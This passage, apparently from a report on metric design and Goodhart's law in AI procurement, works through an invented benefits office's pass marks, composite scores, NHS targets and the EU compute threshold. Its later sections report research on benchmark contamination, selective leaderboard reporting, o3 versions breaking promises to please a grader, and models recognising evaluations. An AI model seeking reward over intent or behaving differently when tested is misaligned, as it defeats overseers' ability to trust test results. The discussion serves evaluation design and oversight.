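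The outcome also depends on whether the metric overrates worse candidates more than better ones. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that if the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, selecting on the metric keeps improving the goal, however the goal and error are related. They call this case benign because the goal improves even though its correlation with the metric weakens among the top scorers.

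The office lacks this protection, since its error varies by 4 points and quality by only 3. Suppose weak suppliers spend the most on polishing their answers for the test, so quality and error have a correlation of −0.83, which means a covariance of −10. The share of a supplier's lead that is due to quality becomes:

(9 − 10) ÷ (9 + 16 − 20) = −0.2

The highest scorer of ten would then score 3.4 points above average, but its expected quality would be 0.7 points below average. The office's choice becomes worse than a random one only when the correlation is below −0.75, which would require widespread polishing by weak suppliers.

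### Pre-gaming the office's metric

Manheim recommends an exercise he calls pre-gaming, in which the designers of a metric imagine how people could game it and then change the metric or the conditions of the reward. It resembles a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and looks for reasons. He warns that organisations often run such exercises badly. The office uses five steps:

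1. Write down the metric, the reward, who gains from it, and what each of them can change.
2. Suppose that a year has passed, the score has risen and claimants are worse off. Each participant writes down alone how this happened. The group includes frontline advisers and someone who has worked for a supplier.
3. Match each story to a mechanism, and estimate what it would cost the supplier and the claimants.
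4. For each serious story, choose a sign that the supplier does not control.
5. Change the metric or the reward, then repeat the exercise on the new version.

Applied to expert marking, the exercise produces four stories.

| How the marks could rise | Mechanism | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winning supplier was lucky | Regressional | Its lead shrinks on new questions | Retest the top two before signing |
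| Answers become so long that claimants miss the point | Extremal | Lengths leave the range in the trial | Follow up extra conversations with long answers |
| The office asks claimants to send shorter, simpler questions | Causal | Marks rise at once, but solved problems do not | Compare marks with outcomes again after any change to the service |
| The assistant gives vague answers that are true but useless | Adversarial | Fewer approved answers lead to solved problems | Count an answer as correct only if it includes the next step and any deadline |

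Vague answers worry the office most because they take the supplier almost no effort to produce. In the trial, experts approved the advice in 125 of 200 conversations, and 132 claimants had their problem solved. If vaguer answers raised approvals to 160 while solved problems fell to 112, the approval score would rise from 62.5% to 80% while the real success rate fell from 66% to 56%.

One participant proposes limiting answers to 150 words, but the office rejects the limit because some housing questions need a longer answer. Manheim cautions against rules that dictate methods. For example, paying teachers for classroom hours discourages preparation, but requiring each kind of preparation stops them from choosing what works best. When the office repeats the exercise, an adviser points out that an assistant could add "phone the office" to every answer, since it would count as a next step. The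 office decides to accept that step only when the claimant needs a member of staff.

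## Combining several measures and setting the pass mark

The invented benefits office uses expert marks to measure how accurate an assistant's advice is, but it also cares about speed and about claimants with limited English. Its two finalists are system A, the assistant that scored 94% on the 400 questions, and system B, a late entrant that got 364 right, or 91%. The office measures speed as the share of answers that arrive within ten seconds.

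| Measure (invented figures) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 94 | 91 |
| Speed | 97 | 84 |
| Accuracy on questions in the wording of claimants with limited English | 75 | 87.5 |
| Average at equal weights | 88.7 | 87.5 |

### Composite scores

A composite score is a weighted sum of several measures. Suppose model A averages 95.5 on the first two measures and scores 75 on the third, while model B averages 87.5 on the first two and scores 87.5 on the third. With equal weights, A wins. If the third measure has a weight of w and the other two share the rest equally, A scores 95.5 − 20.5w and B scores 87.5 whatever w is, so B wins once w passes 8 ÷ 20.5, or about 0.39. Whoever sets the weights after seeing these scores can therefore choose the winner.

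Weights determine how much a gain on one measure offsets a loss on another. With equal weights, one point of speed makes up for one point of accuracy for claimants with limited English. Few committee members would accept that trade-off if asked directly, because a slow answer delays a claimant by a few seconds, while a wrong one can lose them a payment. The committee can instead set the weights from the trade-offs it would accept. If it would give up two points on either of the other measures for one point of accuracy for these claimants, that accuracy gets a weight of 0.5 and B wins.

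The scale of each measure matters as much as its weight. Some evaluators rescale every measure so that the worst bidder gets 0 and the best gets 100. If A and B are the only bidders, A gets 100, 100 and 0, and wins by 66.7 to 33.3. Then a third bidder with no chance of winning enters, with scores of 64, 45 and 80. Its low scores stretch the scales for accuracy and speed, so B's results on those measures rise from 0 to 90 and 75. B now beats A by 88.3 to 66.7, although neither bid has changed. A supplier could exploit this by entering a second, deliberately poor product. Fixed scales, such as the plain percentages in the table, prevent this.

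Suppliers also raise a composite score by improving whichever measure costs least per point. If faster servers cost £1,000 per point and better handling of users with limited English costs £5,000 per point, a supplier paid according to the composite score will buy faster servers.

Combining measures can still help when each is a flawed sign of the same thing. Manheim gives the example of judging a researcher's contribution by a combination of conference invitations, accepted papers, funding and time spent on research, so that the faults of any one measure matter less. He contrasts this with relying on the h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Datasets and software attract fewer citations than their importance deserves, so a university that hires by the h-index undervalues the people who produce them.

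A composite measure is easiest to defend when its parts share a unit. The office's earlier table of expected losses was in effect a composite in pounds, weighted by how often each topic comes up and what a wrong answer costs. Accuracy for claimants with limited English has no unit in common with speed. The two measures also affect different people, and fast answers for fluent speakers don't help a claimant who was given wrong advice.

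### Floors

A floor is a minimum on one measure that good results on other measures cannot make up for. Under the office's one-page specification, it is already a failure if one group does clearly worse than before. If staff give claimants with limited English the right advice 80% of the time, the office has a reason to set the floor for that group at 80%, which would exclude A because it scores 75%.

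That 75% comes from only 40 questions, however, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 86%. B's interval runs from 74% to 95%. Both intervals include the 80% floor, so neither assistant is clearly above or below it. An assistant whose true accuracy was 82% would score below 80% in about 29% of such tests. Both assistants fail if the office requires confidence that an assistant is above the floor, but both pass if it excludes only those it is confident are below. The office has to choose between these rules before it sees the scores, or the supporters of each assistant will argue for whichever rule suits them.

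Adding questions works better than devising a clever rule. The office writes the 250 extra questions it already knew it needed, bringing the total to 290, each from a separate case file. A gets 215 right (74%, interval 69% to 79%) and B gets 252 right (87%, interval 83% to 90%). A now fails under every version of the rule, and B passes.

Each floor, or minimum score, that an institution adds makes an adequate assistant more likely to fail by chance. If an assistant is good enough on ten measures, has a 95% chance of passing each test, and makes independent errors, its chance of passing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. About four in ten such assistants would fail through bad luck. The institution should reserve floors for harms that good scores elsewhere cannot offset, and give each floor enough test questions to make chance failures rare.

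### One main measure with limits on the others

Floors determine which assistants are acceptable, but not which is best. A common solution is to choose the candidate that scores highest on one main measure among those that meet limits on the rest. The office makes accuracy the main measure and sets floors of 80 for speed and for claimants with limited English. These floors rule out A, so the office chooses B without having to decide how many seconds a correct answer is worth.

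| Method | When it is right | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Composite score | Gains on one measure really do make up for losses on another, and the weights have a basis such as money or frequency | A serious weakness disappears in the average |
| Separate floors | Some results are unacceptable whatever else the system does well | Good systems fail by chance, and suppliers stop improving at the floor |
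| One main measure with limits | The institution has one clear goal and several things it must not damage | Pressure concentrates on the main measure |

The third method suits most purchases, since buyers usually know what a product is mainly for. A composite may be better when an institution monitors hundreds of systems and only needs to decide which to inspect first, because an inspector can correct a poor ranking. Thomas and Uminsky's advice to keep metrics separate is sound for anything with serious consequences, but somebody must still decide what happens when the metrics conflict, and writing down the limits settles that before anyone has a favourite.

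### Setting the mark from the costs of error

The office also needs a pass mark for accuracy, and it first tentatively chose a round 95%. It could set a better mark by weighing the consequences of passing a bad system against those of failing a good one. Raising the mark makes the first mistake rarer but the second more common.

Suppose a good system gives right answers 95% of the time and a bad one 90%. Because the office's 400 questions come in groups, they give about as much information as 182 independent ones. The standard error of the score is then 2.2 percentage points for the bad system and 1.6 for the good one. With a pass mark of 92%, the bad system is 0.9 standard errors below the mark and passes 18% of the time, while the good system is 1.86 above it and passes 97% of the time.

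Passing a bad system would cost an estimated £400,000 in claimants' losses and the price of replacing it. Failing a good one would cost £200,000 in delay. If half the candidates are bad, the expected cost per candidate is:

½ × (chance that a bad system passes) × £400,000 + ½ × (chance that a good system fails) × £200,000

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a tool that only drafts replies for staff to check. Passing a bad drafting tool would cost £100,000, because staff catch most of its errors, while failing a good one would waste £400,000 of staff time.

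| Pass mark (invented costs) | Bad system passes | Good system fails | Expected cost, assistant for claimants | Expected cost, drafting tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 33% | 1% | £66,000 | £18,000 |
| 92% | 18% | 3% | £40,000 | £16,000 |
| 93% | 9% | 11% | £29,000 | £26,000 |
| 94% | 4% | 27% | £34,000 | £55,000 |
| 95% | 1% | 50% | £52,000 | £101,000 |

Of these marks, 93% is best for the assistant and 92% for the drafting tool. A mark of 95% would reject half of the good systems, because a system whose true accuracy equals the mark has an even chance of scoring below it.

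By the same reasoning, the office should pass a single candidate if the probability that it is good exceeds the cost of a wrong pass divided by the sum of the costs of a wrong pass and a wrong rejection. The threshold is 400 ÷ 600, or 67%, for the assistant and 100 ÷ 500, or 20%, for the drafting tool.

The share of passing systems that are bad depends on who applies. With a mark of 92% and equal numbers of good and bad candidates, 16% of the systems that pass are bad. If nine in ten candidates are bad, 63% of those that pass the same test are bad. An institution that opens a tender to many unproven suppliers therefore needs a higher mark or a longer test. It must also limit retakes, because a bad system with an 18% chance of passing each time has a 56% chance of passing at least one of four attempts on fresh questions.

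A longer test can reduce both errors at once. With four times as many independent questions and a pass mark of 93%, bad systems would pass less than 1% of the time and good ones would fail less than 1% of the time. The expected cost would fall from £29,000 to about £1,400, so the longer test is worth buying if it costs less than about £27,000 per candidate.

Real systems are not all clearly good or clearly bad. An assistant with a true accuracy of 93% is somewhere in between, but misjudging it does little harm. The estimates of the two costs deserve the most debate, because the office's staff have more reason to remember delays than losses that fall on claimants.

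### Why a pass mark distorts less than a contest

If the office bought whichever assistant scored highest, every supplier with a chance of winning would gain from another point. A supplier at 96% would have to consider paying to give its assistant a style that the experts like, because a rival at 95% might do the same. With a pass mark of 93%, the supplier at 96% would gain almost nothing from that spending.

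A pass mark also limits how far suppliers need to optimise for a metric. In the reward model experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true score fell only after heavy optimisation. Suppliers who can stop at a reachable mark are more likely to stay in the range where the office tested the metric. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisfice" for settling on an option that is good enough, as suppliers can do when there is a pass mark.

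A pass mark shifts the pressure to the suppliers just below it. A supplier at 88% could reach 94% and pass by improving its style, without giving any more correct advice. Results tend to bunch at or slightly above a pass mark, with a gap just below it. A supplier at 93% also has no reason to reach 98%. Once several suppliers pass, the office compares their savings, so they compete on price and may cut whatever the floors do not cover.

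The office can reduce the effect of a hard cutoff by retesting, on new questions, any model that scores within two points of the pass mark, above or below. If the score determines payment rather than approval, a fee that rises steadily between 90% and 96% avoids a large jump in payment for a single point. But this also gives suppliers above 93% a reason to resume working on their scores, so the office would be accepting a little more pressure on all suppliers in exchange for less on those near the mark.

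### Hospital targets in England

The best evidence on the effects of pass marks comes from the English National Health Service (NHS). In the early 2000s, the government gave NHS hospital and ambulance organisations annual star ratings that depended heavily on a few targets, and managers of failing organisations risked losing their jobs. Ambulances had to reach 75% of calls about life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours.

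Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, cite official figures showing that the share of emergency patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. They also collected evidence of gaming. Ambulance response times clustered just under eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some times to bring them below that limit. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% in some services to over 50% in others, which suggests that the services did not all use the same definition.

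Some emergency patients had to wait in ambulances outside a hospital until its staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours of entry. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Bevan and Hood criticise the government for having no adequate system for finding out how much of the improvement was real, but they do not conclude that it was fake.

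In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), Steven Kelman and John Friedman checked other hospital data for signs that hospitals had met the four-hour target by neglecting other work, treating patients worse or gaming the rules. They found large improvements in waiting times and no evidence of the harmful effects they tested for. This is evidence against side effects large enough to show in hospital statistics, but weaker evidence against falsified times, which a study of recorded data can easily miss.

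Many patients left emergency departments just before four hours were up, and Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye (2018) used this bunching to estimate the target's effects in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*. They estimated how waits would have been distributed without the target, and compared what happened to the affected patients with what they would have expected otherwise. The target shortened those patients' waits by about 20 minutes. It also led doctors to order more tests and admit more people to hospital, which raised costs. Yet deaths among these patients fell by 14%, and further comparisons suggest that the shorter waits, rather than the additional admissions, were the reason.

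That result matters most because a manager can misreport a waiting time far more easily than a death. However, it depends on the researchers' estimate of what would have happened without the target, and it applies only to emergency patients. Taken together, the three studies suggest that staff gamed the targets in some places, doctors changed their decisions near the threshold, and emergency patients on the whole probably benefited.

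One likely reason for the benefit is that long waits in an emergency department are themselves dangerous, so even a manager who cared only about the target usually had to do something useful to meet it. But a supplier can raise the benefits office's closure rate without helping claimants, by hiding the option of speaking to staff. Bunching alone therefore does not show that a target has failed, and the office would need to compare outcomes for claimants, as Gruber and colleagues compared deaths.

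### The European Union's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold that triggers extra duties for AI providers. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). This total is the model's training compute. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that has them is classed as carrying systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Its provider, usually the developer, must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

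This threshold is separate from the one for counting as a general-purpose model. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the latter as 10²³ operations, a hundred times lower, together with the ability to generate language, images or audio.

Lawmakers chose training compute because they wanted to catch dangerous models early, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, a passage setting out the law's reasoning, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. It describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability at the time the law took effect. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) lists the practical advantages. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it against hardware records without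 seeing the model's design. Because compute costs money, a threshold also places the burden on organisations that can afford it. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a European Commission Q&A from early 2025, estimated that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

Compute is also related to capability. Erben and colleagues show data on 231 language models in which those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting text. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold usually ends up with a weaker model, so compute is harder to game than a benchmark score.

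The compute threshold relies on the links between compute and capability and between capability and risk. The first link has weakened. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Developers can also improve a finished model by training it a little further on particular skills or by giving it more computing time for each answer. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) identifies distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, as another technique that undermines the threshold.

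Erben and colleagues point out that compute predicts average performance over many tasks much better than performance on a single task. This is a serious gap because the dangers that worry regulators, such as help with making a biological weapon, involve particular abilities. Erben and colleagues also call the link between capability and systemic risk "poorly understood". A moderately capable model with 100 million users might do more harm than a stronger one that few people can use.

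Even the count of operations is uncertain. There is no standard way to measure it across different kinds of model, and every rule about what counts gives developers a reason to choose a design that falls outside it. Outsiders often have to guess. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates undisclosed compute from benchmark results, and its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, so the estimate put the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

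**How the law allows for errors.** The 10²⁵ figure creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can contest. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it, and can include arguments that the model should not count as a systemic risk. The legal text published by the Future of Life Institute allows this only "exceptionally" and requires the arguments to be well substantiated. They must concern the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), so a provider cannot just argue that it is small or that compliance is expensive.

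The Commission can correct the opposite error by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Its criteria include the model's number of users, its access to tools, and evaluations of its capabilities. A provider with new evidence can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The Commission can also change the threshold, or add others, through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that does not require reopening the AI Act.

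These powers make a crude number much easier to defend. In the office's terms, contesting the presumption can correct a wrong fail, and designation can correct a wrong pass. But both require the case-by-case work by the regulator that a simple number was supposed to avoid. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff in July 2026.

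Erben, Negele and two colleagues recommend raising the compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. They think 10²⁵ catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. All four are outside experts who wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which published it on 10 October 2025. Their advice is not the Commission's position.

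They acknowledge that there are reasons to move the threshold in either direction. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. Society's growing ability to defend itself against a given capability is a reason to raise it, and so is the limited number of models that a regulator can examine. The right choice depends on whether the law aims to catch every model above some level of danger or only the newest and strongest. The AI Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold over time. But if a regulator is worried about what a particular model can do, advances in other models are little reason to raise it.

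Erben and colleagues also describe a threshold that moves automatically, for example to a tenth of the largest known training run. Epoch AI's list, with data from about mid-2025, shows how much the choice of threshold matters. It contains 33 models with an estimated training compute of at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 also reached that level. The list gives a numerical estimate for 25 of the 33.

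| Threshold | Models caught, of the 25 with a numerical estimate |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵, the present law | 25 |
| 4.6 × 10²⁵, a tenth of the estimate for Grok-3, the largest on the list | 6 |
| 10²⁶, the study's recommendation | 2 |

The six models include Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, so even a moving threshold can cover an old model trained with a lot of compute.

Raising the threshold would help only temporarily. Epoch AI separately projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, so a fixed threshold at 10²⁶ would cover more than the intended 10 to 20 models within about 15 months of the study's publication. For the existing threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. The proposal for regular reviews is therefore more important than the proposed number.

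Governments had begun pressing for a change to the threshold before the study came out. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. The governments' wish to help their own companies does not make their case wrong, but it is a reason to ask which models would escape scrutiny as well as how much companies would save.

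LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) described an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. This is awkward, because better criteria would help the Commission judge models that the threshold misclassifies.

By April, the Commission had still not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the law relied on a threshold from 2023 and that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months. He described a conflict between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules. Both aims are legitimate, and companies do need to know their duties before they commit tens of millions of euros to training. A published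 schedule of reviews would serve both aims better than an unexpected change or an indefinite wait.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It postponed many duties for high-risk systems, but Mayer Brown's account of the changes lists none to the 10²⁵ threshold. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026), so misclassifying a model can now be expensive.

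In November 2026, an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare, including their use of compute. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The Commission's scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise on enforcement, met on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control among the subjects they discussed, but does not mention the compute threshold. No delegated act changing the threshold seems to have come out by early December, so the 2023 figure of 10²⁵ still determines which providers must notify the Commission.

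## Keeping the test from being gamed

System B met the invented benefits office's floors but scored only 91% for accuracy. That is within two points of the 93% pass mark, so under the office's rule B gets a retest on new questions. B's supplier has now seen the first 400 questions and stands to win a contract. A higher score on the retest could mean better advice, or it could have one of four other causes.

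| Route | How the score rises | Warning sign | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model met test items, or close copies, in training | It does much worse on new items of similar difficulty | Private or newly written items |
| Selective reporting | A supplier makes many attempts and publishes the best | The lead shrinks on a fresh test | A limit on attempts and a record of all of them |
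| Training toward the grader | Training strengthens whatever the marker rewards, useful or not | Answers change when the marker's preferences seem to change | A marking method the supplier has not trained on |
| Behaving differently when tested | The model, or software around it, responds to signs of a test | Results in ordinary use differ from test results | Tests that resemble ordinary use |

Most of these problems can inflate even an honest supplier's scores, because test items can enter the training data by accident and a model can learn to give answers its grader favours without anyone intending it.

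### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which includes many public benchmarks and their answers. A model that has memorised an answer gets the item right without the skill that the item should test. If a share c of the items has leaked, the model gets all of those right, and its true accuracy is p, it will score:

c + (1 − c) × p

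If a model's true accuracy is 80%, leaking a quarter of the test items raises its score to 85%, and leaking half raises it to 90%.

*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) collects evidence that models memorise test problems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. GPT-4 regularly solved "easy" problems added before 5 September 2021, but none added after that date. Newer models solve much harder problems, so the result does not show what AI can do now. It is still good evidence of memorisation, because a gradual change in difficulty would not produce such a sharp break.

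Another experiment, GSM-Symbolic, turned mathematical word problems into templates and filled in different values. Models' results varied noticeably when only the numbers changed. Adding one irrelevant clause lowered performance by up to 65%. The varying results suggest models had partly memorised the original problems, but the drop caused by the irrelevant clause may reflect weak reasoning instead.

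Some developers have disclosed contamination, but most say nothing either way. According to the Issues in Science and Technology article by Gasser and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 technical report that several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into the training data, and Meta reported similar problems with Llama 2. Roig notes that only nine of 30 prominent models researchers examined in October 2024 came with information about overlap between training and test data. A buyer therefore usually has to check for contamination independently.

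### Publishing the best of many attempts

A supplier that takes a test many times can publish its luckiest result. The best-documented dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, while a lead of 11 points should give it about 52%.

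*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that some developers tested several versions of a model privately and then published the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

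To measure how much an extra attempt helps, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model without telling the site's operators. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between them is only noise. That is correct, but the problem remains because a developer who can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one.

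The operators have a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive.

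Differences in how widely the versions' scores vary explain much of the disagreement. The best of 20 random scores lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 lies 2.25 above it. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a gain of 11 points from 50 versions implies about 5. A standard deviation of 5 points fits equally good versions whose scores differ only by luck, while 27 points fits versions that voters like to different degrees, so part of that gain is genuine. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But if one developer enters 27 versions and another enters one, their ranks also reflect the number of attempts.

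Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclose this. The operators say that any developer may test as many versions as the site has capacity for, and that they helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025.

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. They also asked for a complete list of retired models, because they had counted 205 that had dropped out, while the official list contained 47. LMArena's May 2025 policy meets some of these requests. If a developer tested more than ten versions at once, the site marks the released model's score as "provisional" until the model receives 2,000 fresh votes. The site also promised a public list of retired models. But developers can still test several versions, receive the results privately and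 withdraw the weaker ones.

New votes reduce a lucky early gain only slowly if the old votes stay in the total. Adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point gain to about 7 points, while counting only the new votes would remove it.

The invented office therefore counts only the new answers in a retest. It lets each supplier enter one named version and take at most one retest, and it records every result. The contract also requires the supplier to provide the tested version, because Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a model on the public leaderboard was the one customers could use.

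### Learning to please the grader

Training a model on material similar to a test can raise its score without it memorising any of the items, while barely improving its results on other tasks. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had little benefit on other tasks. Chatbot Arena's operators point out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and is marked by an AI instead of human voters, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much on the site itself.

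Training can also make a model sensitive to what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. A model may be optimizing for the grader's score or for what its developers intended, but as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the model behaves the same either way, and a good score cannot show which goal it has.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure whether a model is seeking reward. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set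 reversed these preferences. Both copies then did a programming task in which they could either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
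| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The later version usually broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted something else, but a tester who saw only its 9% result would have called it trustworthy.

The researchers found a similar trend with harmless preferences about programming style, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the o3 versions followed the grader's preference more as training went on, although the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership and left the grader out, the results changed comparatively little. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the unmodified version and 86 in a version that others had trained to cheat on tests.

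Buyers can learn from the study that training against a grader may increase this sensitivity, and that ordinary test scores will not reveal it. The percentages do not describe a product on sale, because the o3 versions came from a run without safety training and the promise task forced a choice that users may rarely present.

The invented office cannot retrain a supplier's model, but it can try a cruder comparison. It asks the assistant 100 questions whose answers should mention a deadline, first with a note that the markers prefer short answers and then with a note that they prefer complete ones. The assistant leaves out the deadline 12 times with the first note and 3 times with the second. The office asks the supplier to explain the difference, since a claimant needs the deadline whatever the markers prefer. The office would have learned less from unchanged answers because, as Højmark and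 colleagues warn, a capable model may recognise a stated preference as a test and respond to what it infers the tester wants.

The office's main protection is to have its experts use a marking guide that no supplier has seen, and to keep comparing their marks with the number of problems solved.

### Behaving differently during a test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen had been cheating on emissions tests. The company's engineers had written software that recognised when a test was under way and changed how the car ran until it was over. The regulator was measuring the cars' actual emissions, but under conditions that the manufacturer could identify.

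Gasser and colleagues, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, warn that a developer could deliberately build an AI system that behaves differently under test, as Volkswagen did with its cars. They also see a risk that a model could come to do this without any instruction, in which case an investigator might find no dishonest engineer.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is now common in leading models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site Ifeng, describing AISI's findings, reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

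A model can suspect a test and still answer as it would have otherwise, so this figure does not mean that the model misbehaved, or even behaved differently, in 96% of runs. The problem with Volkswagen's cars was that they polluted more on the road than in the test, and for AI, too, the important measurement is the difference in behaviour between testing and real use.

Published figures give little information about that difference. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, examines Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. Reviewers used tools that read a model's internal states, and an AI judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the audit transcripts reached the level at which the internal evidence linked this awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36%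 for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. The post's criticism is fair, because a buyer cannot adjust a safety score for evaluation awareness without knowing whether the awareness made the model more careful and how large the effect was.

The invented office measures the difference directly when it retests system B. It prepares 400 new questions and randomly splits them in half. Staff posing as claimants send one half through the ordinary chat page, and the office asks the other half in a session labelled as a test.

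| Setting (invented figures) | Questions | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test | 200 | 188 | 94% |
| Ordinary chat page | 200 | 186 | 93% |
| Both | 400 | 374 | 93.5% |

B passes with 93.5%. The two settings differ by one percentage point, with a margin of error of 4.8 points, so the office can rule out a drop of more than about 6 points outside the labelled test. The comparison would miss a smaller drop. It would also miss a larger one if B recognised the disguised questions as a test, so the staff write them with the same length, spelling mistakes and missing details as real messages.

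### What each defence costs

The simplest defence against contamination is to keep the test items where developers cannot see them. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme built on this idea, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations that hold unpublished data can submit a dataset and a task, and developers can volunteer their models for testing. The data providers learn how leading models perform on their task, and the developers learn how their models compare with others on data that no model has trained on.

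At launch, AITE has three tests and results from a single model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tests (NIST, 2026). The first tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. The public leaderboard will show the uncertainty of each score, which many commercial rankings leave out.

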